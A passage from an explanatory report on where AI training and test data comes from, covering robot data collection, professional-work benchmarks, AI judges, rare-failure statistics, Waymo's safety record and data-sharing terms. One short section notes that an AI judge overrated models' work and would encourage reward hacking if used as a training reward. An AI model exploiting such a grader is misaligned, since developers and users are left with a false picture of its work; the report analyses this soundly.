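The record begins only when the tool starts to turn, so it doesn't show how the worker picked up the screw or held the panel straight. Faults are also rare. At a hypothetical rate of 50 faulty screws per million, a model that classifies every screw as sound is right 99.995% of the time but detects no faults. A new screwdriver or a different supplier can also shift all the readings, making older ones less relevant.

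In simulation, a program calculates how objects move when a robot pushes or drops them. Developers can read the exact position of every object, so the robot's attempts are easy to score. But the model can learn the simulation's errors. If the simulated boxes are less slippery than real ones, the robot learns to hold them too loosely.

Developers reduce this risk by randomly varying mass, friction and lighting during training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the model has practised. According to a16z, robots trained this way can now do much of their walking, and a growing share of their object handling, without training on real data. But developers can only vary what the simulation includes. Flattened cardboard boxes, for example, tend to bend and stick together. If the programmers didn't model sticking, varying the friction won't teach a robot to separate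 two sheets.

### China's robot data centres

In remote operation, a person steers the robot with hand controllers or a motion-capture suit while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. The recordings are ready for fine-tuning because the actions already fit the robot's body. Each hour of data takes a robot and at least an hour of a person's time.

China is doing this on a large scale, and its five-year plan for 2026–2030 includes developing training centres. At the end of June 2026, it had more than 70 "embodied AI training grounds" in operation and over 40 more planned or under construction, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* reports that the research firm Interact Analysis counted 64 in operation at the end of April.

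The largest training center is in Beijing's Shijingshan district. A state-owned group owns 67% of it, and the robot maker Leju owns the rest. The Business Times puts the planned investment at 700 million yuan ($104 million), of which the first three phases have received 200 million. Operators there repeatedly fold clothes, scan parcels and put trays in microwave ovens. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum* reports that each robot produces about four hours of data per day. With 100 robots, this comes to 400 hours a day, or 12,000 two-minute recordings.

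A state-funded centre in Wuhan produces less data per robot. Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) reports that 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts use 46 robots to produce about 100 usable hours of data a day, or 2.2 hours per robot. If all 70 work every day, the centre pays for 560 hours of steering to get those 100 hours. Other employees then watch the video and label every few seconds with phrases such as "extend arm".

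Shared centres can save small firms money. The founder of one robot company told Xinhua that the training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan. But these figures come from the centres, their tenants and state media, and the number of hours recorded measures effort rather than results. A better test would be to train the same robot model with and without a centre's data and compare the two versions in a real warehouse.

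Location also matters, because a replica kitchen in a hall contains only the objects someone put there. Karl Pertsch, an organiser of Open X-Embodiment, told Davison that most of that project's data had the same limitation because it came from laboratories. For DROID, a part of the project, 50 people on three continents collected data in more realistic places, including students' homes. One of Pertsch's colleagues drove robots around in rented vans.

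### Learning from video of people

People already do physical work all day, so a developer could record them with head-mounted cameras instead of buying robots. The largest published test of this idea is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), in which a team led by NVIDIA trained a robot on 20,854 hours of such video from homes, shops, factories and schools.

The video contains no robot actions, so the researchers inferred them. Software estimated how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in every frame. The researchers converted these points into wrist movements and the angles of the 22 joints in a robot hand. They then trained a vision-language-action model to predict the hands' next movements from camera images and a written instruction.

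The team used a much smaller dataset to connect the human movements to the robot. It covered 344 tabletop tasks and included about 50 hours of recordings of people and four hours of a remotely operated robot, all made with the same camera arrangement. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model, usually on 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The test tasks included unscrewing a bottle cap, separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe.

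The full procedure improved the average success rate by 54% over a model without this pretraining. Zheng and colleagues separately tested different amounts of human video without the small matched dataset. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that the robot's average task completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. That is an average gain of about 0.095 each time the hours doubled. If that continued, 40,000 hours would give about 0.8, but the gains must eventually shrink because the score cannot rise above 1.

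The evidence is limited because, for most tasks, the researchers tested only two training runs with ten attempts each, and the robot's hand closely resembled a human one. The method also raised success by more than 30 percentage points on two tasks for a robot with three-fingered hands. The survey still describes how well it would work for hands very unlike ours as an open question.

Other researchers disagree about how far human video can replace robot data. *EgoStudy* (2026) warns that even accurate hand tracking may not be enough, because people and robots move differently. It also cites HumanScale, a project in which carefully selected human demonstrations worked better for pretraining than an equal amount of robot data. *ActiveScale* (2026) cites work by Kareer and colleagues in which robots began to benefit from human video once their own training data was diverse enough. Pertsch thinks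 developers will still need a lot of robot data for fine control. Zheng and colleagues' results partly fit his view, since their robot never worked from video alone.

Worn cameras record how a worker looks around, which remote operation may not. People move their heads to find an object or see past an obstacle, and *ActiveScale* uses these movements to teach robots where to point their cameras. But video doesn't record force. Hao-Shu Fang, who created RH20T, wants workers to also wear devices that record touch and hand position. These would supply the missing data, but workers would have more to wear and more reason to object.

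### Two collection plans

The following comparison uses illustrative figures for a developer choosing between robots and cameras.

| | 100 remotely operated robots | 1,000 workers with cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per day, each | 16 | 6 |
| Days per year | 300 | 250 |
| Hours per year | 480,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Robot actions | Yes | No |
| Force readings | If the robots have the sensors | No |

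The cameras yield about three times as many hours. But 16 hours a day is optimistic for a robot, even with two shifts of operators. The 100 robots would produce 120,000 hours a year at Shijingshan's four hours a day, or about 65,000 at Wuhan's rate. The cameras would then yield about 12 or 23 times as many hours as the robots. Some of the workers' video would be unusable because their hands were out of view or the camera filmed something private. If the developer discarded half, 750,000 hours would remain.

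The plans also differ in labor costs. Operators steer robots only to produce data, so the developer pays for all of their time. The workers with cameras are already paid for their jobs, so the developer's added costs are the equipment, the processing and whatever the workers receive for agreeing to take part.

At six hours a day, the 1,000 workers would take less than four days to record as much video as Zheng and colleagues used. Their video would be far less varied, however, if they all sorted parcels in one warehouse. Most of the NVIDIA team's video came from a collection that covered 6,015 tasks in 9,869 places. A developer would therefore do better to spread the cameras across many employers, even if that meant fewer hours of video. The developer would also need some robots, though perhaps only a few. In the NVIDIA project, the matched dataset contained one hour of robot data for every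 5,000 hours of human video, not counting demonstrations of the test tasks.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

As in office work, demonstrations rarely cover the learner's own mistakes, so developers also let the robot attempt the task and learn from the results. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the start-up Physical Intelligence trained robots this way to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes.

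A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. That alone doesn't reveal which of several thousand movements mattered, so the researchers train a second model to look at the scene and estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. The estimate, with a minus sign, is the value V. Each step has a reward r of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The advantage of the action at time t, measured over the next N steps, is

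Aₜ = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

where oₜ is what the robot observes at time t and n stands for N. Suppose the robot is holding a shirt with an estimated 100 steps to go (all figures in this example are invented). Ten steps later, the estimate is 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot saved ten steps more than expected. If it had dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 120, the advantage would have been −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

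The researchers mark each action as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. They always mark a person's corrections as positive. The robot's model trains on all the actions and their marks, so it also learns from bad attempts which actions count as negative. In later use, the developers ask it for positive actions.

Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts across four robots in each of two rounds, with no corrections. If each attempt took 200 seconds, the limit for a successful fold, 300 attempts would take under 17 robot-hours. Successful folds per hour rose by 50%. The box task used more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round and reached double their starting level after the second. On the espresso task and a harder laundry task,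 the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general model that Physical Intelligence trained on the records of earlier models, each of which had learned a single task. The training data included failures, weak demonstrations and human video. Each robot attempt could carry labels for speed, quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the model is in use, the developers request high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. The general model matched the specialised ones on their own tasks and was faster at the box and varied laundry tasks. When the researchers left out either the earlier models' records or the labels, it did worse on every task. A company that can afford to label its robots' failed attempts may therefore lose useful data by deleting them.

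### Learning across a fleet

Robots can also pool what they learn. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, ran 16 robots for four hours on eight tasks, including restocking shop shelves, making tea and packing shoes. They used about 60 hours of the robots' attempts to update one shared model as the data arrived. The model's average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and the increase was larger on the long tasks, from 0.79 to 0.91. A model trained only on demonstrations averaged 0.76 across all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues call the average a success rate, but on the long tasks their raters gave half a point for a step that took a second try, so 0.95 is not the share of jobs the robots completed without problems.

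*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with up to 96 robots. When one robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for about ten that passed through a similar situation. It then trains more often on what those robots did next.

The researchers tested the trained models on two robots that had not supplied any training data, with 120 attempts per task. The hardest task for the fleet was putting a phone, charger, cable, case and manual into a box and closing the lid. The starting model succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Training with 16 robots raised this to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%, or two failures in 120. Training with eight robots made the model worse, both on this task and on assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that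 a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to match its failures.

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced about six times as much data as 16. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more hours. It does show that how the researchers picked successes matters. When they used 16 robots but picked successes at random, the success rate was 64.2%, 15 points below the starting model's.

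The trained model also did better than people steering the same type of robot. Six operators packed the phone correctly in 75% of their attempts, so a model that only imitated them would have learned from people who often made mistakes. The mistakes probably came from the remote controls, since most people can put a phone in a box by hand.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* also tests Physical Intelligence's method, which left phone packing at 75.0%, slightly below the starting model. The researchers ran only one round, and Physical Intelligence's own box-folding robots had also become slower after one round. Such comparisons depend heavily on how much effort a team puts into its rivals' methods.

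All of these projects needed people beside the robots. In the 96-robot experiment, operators judged each attempt and reset the scene. A robot in the fleet had a fault every 22 minutes on average, although faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. Suppose each packing attempt takes two and a half minutes, and judging and resetting it takes another half a minute (an invented figure). Each robot would then make 20 attempts an hour and the fleet would make 1,920. Judging those attempts and unpacking the boxes would occupy 16 people full time.

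On a real packing line, nobody would need to unpack the boxes. The conveyor would bring the next phone, and the inspector who already checks finished boxes could supply the label. Pertsch expects the cost of robot data to fall quickly once robots do paid work, because the income will cover part of the cost of collecting the data. But a customer would notice two bad boxes in every 120, and the starting model would have spoiled 25 in every 120.

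## Testing AI systems on real work

The researchers who trained robots to pack phones knew that two of 120 boxes were bad because an operator looked inside each one. To test a model, developers need a task with a known starting point and a way to tell whether the attempt succeeded, both of which they also need for RL. A sector that doesn't record its work therefore lacks tests as well as training data, so developers can't tell whether a new model does the work better than the old one.

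Suppose a developer sells a model that advises managers on reorganising their teams. The old version recommends merging two departments, and the new one recommends keeping them separate. The firm can't try both, so the developer doesn't know which version to release. Cursor checks before each release whether an update made its model worse, but this developer can't. It also can't work out which of the demonstrations it bought were worth the money.

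A sector with some records may still have too few for a useful test. A developer needs about 1,600 tasks per version to reliably detect an improvement in success rate from 80% to 84%, according to the rule of thumb for comparing two versions of a web page. With 100 tasks per version, the developer could reliably detect only a jump of about 16 points, and so could make several smaller improvements without noticing any of them. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, but someone still has to find them and establish the right answers.

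### Which occupations the tests cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields where people do much of their work on computers hardly appear.

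| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The 43 benchmarks contain 19,179 examples, of which about 270 involve management work and fewer than 60 involve legal work. The tests also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. Programming tasks are usually both, and people's use of AI is also concentrated in programming.

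The researchers produced these figures by having GPT-5 read each task's instructions and pick every matching field and activity from lists derived from O\*NET. Because processing every task would have been expensive, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches until new batches of five tasks added almost no new fields or activities. This left 10,288 tasks in total. The sampling cut WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, from 16,833 tasks to 300, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, from 2,294 to 300. As a result, a very large benchmark has no more weight in the percentages than a medium-sized one.

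People agreed with GPT-5's choices about nine times in ten, although the paper's main text and appendix describe this check differently (90 examples in one, 20 from each benchmark in the other). With that error rate, the true share of legal examples could be several times 0.3%, which would still be small. The figures for digital work are less certain. Another model labelled each duty in O\*NET as digital or physical, with no option for conversation. Settling a dispute between two colleagues is neither digital nor physical, so the 88% for management probably overstates how much of a manager's job an AI system could do through a computer.

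The study also can't cover the private tests that AI companies run, and it includes only two benchmarks of physical work.

### Three tests built from professional work

OpenAI built GDPval to cover more of the economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task contains a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional made in response. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

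For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which. A comparison takes over an hour. The model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate its work at least as good. Two experts agree only 71% of the time. When OpenAI asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing work, they thought the model should have won in about 23% of cases.

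The best model scored 47.6% when OpenAI launched the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 has since scored 83.0%. For newer models, the company Artificial Analysis runs a version that compares models with each other using Elo ratings. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, but the ratings don't measure how often either model matches a professional.

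*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that clients paid for, including product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, who received $41 on average for each sample of past work they provided. The projects had taken the freelancers 28.9 hours on average and cost clients about $633. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as the commissioned job.

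The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems because the best system at launch completed only 2.5% of the projects. Two evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Agreement will be a harder test of the grading as more of the work comes close to professional quality.

Claude Fable 5 achieved the highest score so far in mid-2026, with 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder had earlier reported 16.1%, based on 218 completed evaluations, which would have fallen to 14.6% if the model had failed the other 22 projects. Part of the rise since the benchmark's launch may come from a better setup for the newer models, which had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second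 AI agent that criticised their drafts.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the 130 tasks in *JobBench* from duties that workers say they would like to hand over. They chose the duties, which span 35 occupations, using a survey of more than 1,500 workers. In one reporter's task, for example, the model checks water-quality records from several years against official guidance and identifies the communities at risk. The files may contradict each other, so the model has to decide which to trust.

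An AI judge marks each result against about 36 yes-or-no criteria. Li and colleagues group the criteria into chains, and the work gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. This penalises work that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. It also lowers scores: a model that meets each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently, gets credit for a chain of all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks.

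| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | JobBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals' own work | Finished freelance projects | Duties that workers want to delegate |
| Grader | Experts in the occupation | People judging as a client would | An AI model with a checklist |
| What the score counts | Comparisons the AI wins or ties | Projects a client would accept | Weighted credit for completed chains |
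| Recent high score | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 45.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

All three scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so current models would probably score higher. But they still fail more than half of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, at 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%.

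### Why the scores differ so much

In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, while most freelance projects in the index need visual or audio work, at which models are weaker. The projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Models could write code in minutes that would take a person hours but could not transcribe a short piece of music.

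Both benchmarks supply everything needed at the start. An employee usually has to find out what the boss wants, ask for missing files, and revise the work after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. For reasons like these, Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals will delegate more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI can take over their whole jobs.

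Slow feedback limits tests as well as training data. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, some because evaluators would have had to wait for the results, as with improving a website's search ranking. They also dropped projects that required dealing with people. The index can therefore include an animation that took 100 hours to make, because an evaluator can watch it in a minute, but not a short piece of advice that takes three months to prove right or wrong.

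JobBench kept a task only if several AI agents' attempts together met more than 90% of its requirements. This removed impossible and badly written tasks, but it would also have removed sound tasks that no current model could do. A benchmark built this way is therefore good for ranking current models but poor for finding weaknesses they all share.

### AI judges that overestimate AI work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers want models to do it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens the AI's and the freelancer's versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%, then used it to grade two newer models.

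| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge mostly ranked the models in the right order but greatly overestimated their success. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, and AI systems are still weak at using such software. Using this judge as the reward in training would therefore encourage reward hacking.

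JobBench is less exposed to this problem because many of its criteria concern specific numbers and facts. Its builders compared their cheap AI judge with a stronger one and found that the scores differed by no more than 0.7 points. But two AI judges can agree while making the same mistakes, so this check does not replace a comparison with human experts.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

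Software has the best automatic graders, but even there, work that passes often isn't good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program. The maintainers of an open-source project review each PR and decide whether to merge it into the program. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems.

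The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic grader, after METR corrected for inconsistency in their decisions. METR estimated this inconsistency by mixing in human-written changes that the projects had already merged, of which the maintainers accepted only 68%. So if they accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR would count this as 50% of the human level (34/68).

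Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the program or didn't fully solve the problem. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, faults that SWE-bench's tests don't check for.

The result means that a developer who relies on the automatic score will overestimate how much of a model's code people would accept as it stands. It doesn't show that half of the agents' work was worthless, because the agents got only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. The agents also dated from 2024 and 2025, and three projects are a small sample.

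Checking and redoing work also reduces the benefit to users. In the GDPval study, an expert took 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster. But an expert also needed 109 minutes to review the result, and GPT-5's work was good enough only 39% of the time. If the expert does the whole task again whenever the model fails, the average time is

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

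This is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the model's work were good enough 83% of the time and nothing else changed, the average time would fall to about 182 minutes, or 2.2 times faster. Even a perfect model would make the work at most 3.6 times faster until people could safely spend less time checking it. Whether they can depends on how rare the model's serious mistakes are.

### How much use it takes to show that failures are rare

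A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can show that a model usually succeeds, but not that it almost never fails badly. GPT-5 lost about six in ten of its comparisons on GDPval. Experts rated about 3% of the losing work, or nearly 2% of all its work, as catastrophic, meaning that using it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a false diagnosis. A model that failed this badly once in 10,000 jobs would most likely have no such failure in 220 tasks.

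Suppose a model fails at a rate p and each job is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n jobs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

According to what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate of catastrophic failure could still be as high as 1.4%, or one in 73, after 220 tasks without one. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a catastrophic failure, or about 47,000 tasks in total if one occurs.

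The imaginary insurance team from earlier handles 12,000 claims a year, so it would need two and a half years to handle 30,000. If the most important failures occur only in fraudulent claims, which make up 2% of the total, the team would need 1.5 million claims to see 30,000 fraudulent ones. That would take 125 years, so several insurers would have to pool their results or accept weaker evidence.

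These figures also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the insurer needs twice as many clean claims. The count applies only to one version of the model doing one mix of work. After an update, the old results are useful only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way, and developers may release many versions in two and a half years.

### Road deaths and Waymo's record

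Driving is the best-known case of this problem. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

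A commercial service can cover that distance much faster. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a person at the wheel by the end of September 2025. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would still have had about a one in four chance of no deaths, so a record of no deaths would have been only weak evidence that they were safer.

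Waymo's record also depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A count of all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo would include this one, although the software did nothing to cause it. Excluding such deaths requires someone to assign blame, and a fair comparison with human drivers would have to apply the same rule to them.

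Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so useful evidence about them accumulates sooner. Over those 127 million miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how often human drivers crash in those cities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the early safety records of self-driving cars as promising.

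Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but they don't prove it, because a rare fault could cause a small number of unusually deadly crashes. The results also come from the places where Waymo operates. Millions of miles in Phoenix are good evidence of how its cars drive on wide, dry roads, but they provide very little evidence about how the cars would handle a snowstorm.

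## Who may use the data

Waymo owns its cars, writes their software and keeps their logs, so it can train on the logs without asking a customer. Most records of work involve more parties. The file on a water damage claim may contain the customer's address, the insurer's reasons for paying, a plumber's prices, and suggestions from an AI company's model. To train on that file, the AI company needs the insurer's agreement and a lawful reason to use the customer's details.

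### What customers agree to

AI companies have different rules for individuals and businesses. The table is based on Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). For Google's chat app, it relies on a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

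| Company | Individuals | Businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | Does not train on Claude for Work or API data by default |
| OpenAI | Trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out | Does not train on ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or API data by default |
| Google | Trains on Gemini chats while "Keep Activity" is on, and on unpaid API use | Does not use data from the paid Gemini API to improve its products |
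| GitHub Copilot | Trains on Free, Pro and Pro+ sessions unless the user opts out | Does not train on Business or Enterprise sessions |

(An API lets a customer's own programs send requests to a model.)

Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025. Under an earlier policy, it trained on a chat only if the user had opted in or reported the chat, or if the chat had been flagged for safety review. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether to allow training on their chats, and from 8 October they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It presents the change as a choice for users. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use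 the data unless the user turns the setting off.

GitHub made a similar change on 24 April 2026. It had built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written samples, then added records of Microsoft employees using the product. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more suggestions in several languages as a result, but gives no figures. It now also collects individual users' requests, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub does not train on code stored in private projects, but it may train on the code Copilot reads while an individual user works on one, so a private project can end up in the training data a few lines at a time.

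Some employers have responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars staff from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have switched training off and obtained written approval.

Whether paying changes the default depends on the product. Google uses prompts sent to the unpaid Gemini API to improve its products, but not prompts sent to the paid one. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans as sharing data by default. Some uses can also continue after a user opts out. Users of Google's chat app can stop their chats from being used to improve its AI, but Google can still turn the chats into anonymised data to improve its services (Google, 2026).

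Business terms also have a small gap. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, an employee who clicks thumbs up or down sends Anthropic the entire conversation, which it may keep for up to five years and use for training. The conversation includes any customer's letter that a claims handler has pasted into the chat. Administrators can turn the rating buttons off.

These defaults affect which kinds of work appear in the training data, as well as how much data there is. Hospitals, banks and law firms mostly buy business plans, so their work stays out. The professional work that remains comes largely from freelancers and from employees using personal accounts, sometimes against their employer's rules.

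### What AI companies pay for business data

A business can choose to share its data, and two companies have published what they offer in return. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a discount, available until July 2025, for organisations that shared their Claude Code sessions. For its mid-priced Sonnet models, Anthropic took $0.90 off each million ordinary input tokens and $0.09 off each million that the model reread from temporary storage. A session with 200,000 ordinary input tokens and 2 million reread ones would have saved the customer 36 cents, so a firm with 10,000 such sessions a month would have saved $3,600 a month. The programme continues, but its page no longer lists a discount.

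OpenAI instead offers free tokens to organisations that share their API traffic. It began the offer in December 2024, with up to 11 million tokens a day, and originally planned to end it after three months. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* shows that qualifying organisations can still get up to a million tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Newer or smaller customers get a quarter of that, and Enterprise customers can't take part.

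The same page asks organisations not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information. To comply, an insurer would have to strip most of the content from its claim files before sharing them. The offer is therefore better suited to collecting ordinary requests than to collecting the private records of skilled work that AI companies lack.

### Why firms refuse to share

Economists call data nonrival because one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti modeled this in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). In a simplified version, a firm's productivity is proportional to D^η, where D is the amount of data it can use and η measures how much data helps. Suppose ten insurers each have 12,000 claims and η is 0.1 (an invented value). If they pool their claims, each can use 120,000 and becomes 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26 times as productive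 without processing any extra claims.

But an insurer that shares its claims also helps its rivals. Jones and Tonetti find that firms that own data may hoard it because they fear a competitor will use it to replace them. In their model, the results are much better if consumers own the data, since consumers can sell it to many firms while weighing each sale against their privacy. In practice, a policyholder owns only one or two claims and can't supply the handler's reasoning, so someone would still have to assemble the dataset.

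Buyers face a different problem, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what information is worth before seeing it, but once it has seen the information, it no longer needs to pay. An insurer could offer 500 of its 12,000 claims as a sample, but it might choose the best ones, and the sample could already contain the unusual cases the buyer wanted. The buyer could instead train a small model on the full set, inside a computer system that neither side can copy from, and pay according to how much the model's score improved on test claims. This costs money and requires a good test, which many sectors lack.

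The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gives similar reasons for the shortage of shared data. It adds two more: unclear property rights and the fixed cost of preparing records, which is hardest on small firms. It also notes that there is no standard public marketplace for data, so buyers and sellers mostly negotiate each deal separately.

### Whether a high price would overcome refusal

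Forethought expects many firms to agree eventually to sell their data. AI trained on a firm's data could create much more value across the economy than the firm could earn from the data alone, so an AI company could pay the firm more than all the profit it expects to make, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Forethought accepts that the gain is much smaller today, which would explain why such sales are rare.

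A deal is possible only if the AI company can collect enough of the data's value to compensate the seller. Suppose one insurer's claims data would help a model save 50 insurers $1 million a year each, or $50 million in total, but the seller would lose $10 million a year in profit as its rivals caught up. If the AI company can charge customers 30% of their savings, it collects $15 million a year and can compensate the seller. If competition between AI companies pushes its share down to 15%, it collects $7.5 million, which is too little, even though the sale would benefit the economy as a whole.

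Several sellers can also block each other. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry with three companies, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, which each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, and the third company takes $4 because it controls the only data still missing. However the $9 is divided, at least one company gets $3 or less and could make $4 by holding out. To satisfy all three, the AI company would have to pay each of them $4, or $12 in total, which is more than the industry makes.

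Forethought is unsure how realistic this is. The problem also depends on the order of the deals. If two companies sell and the third doesn't, the two sellers end up with $1 between them, down from $2, so they should refuse to sell unless the third does too. If the contract takes effect only when all three have signed, a holdout keeps its original $1 instead of getting $4. Such contracts are much harder to arrange among 300 companies, some of which may compete with the AI company or overestimate their data's value.

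Reed thinks organisations with records of real economic activity have far more power than they realise and should use it. He has Europe particularly in mind, because it has a great deal of industrial and scientific data but little chance of building the leading models. The published discounts for coding sessions don't show whether he is right, since they apply to records that firms were fairly willing to share.

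Forethought puts more weight on a second kind of deal, in which an AI company fine-tunes a model on one firm's records and lets only that firm use it. The insurer would keep its advantage over rivals, but the general model would learn nothing from the insurer's claims. If 50 insurers made such deals, each would have a model trained on its own 12,000 claims, and none would have enough fraud cases to learn from. Exclusive deals can therefore automate work at individual firms without filling the gap in the general model's coverage.

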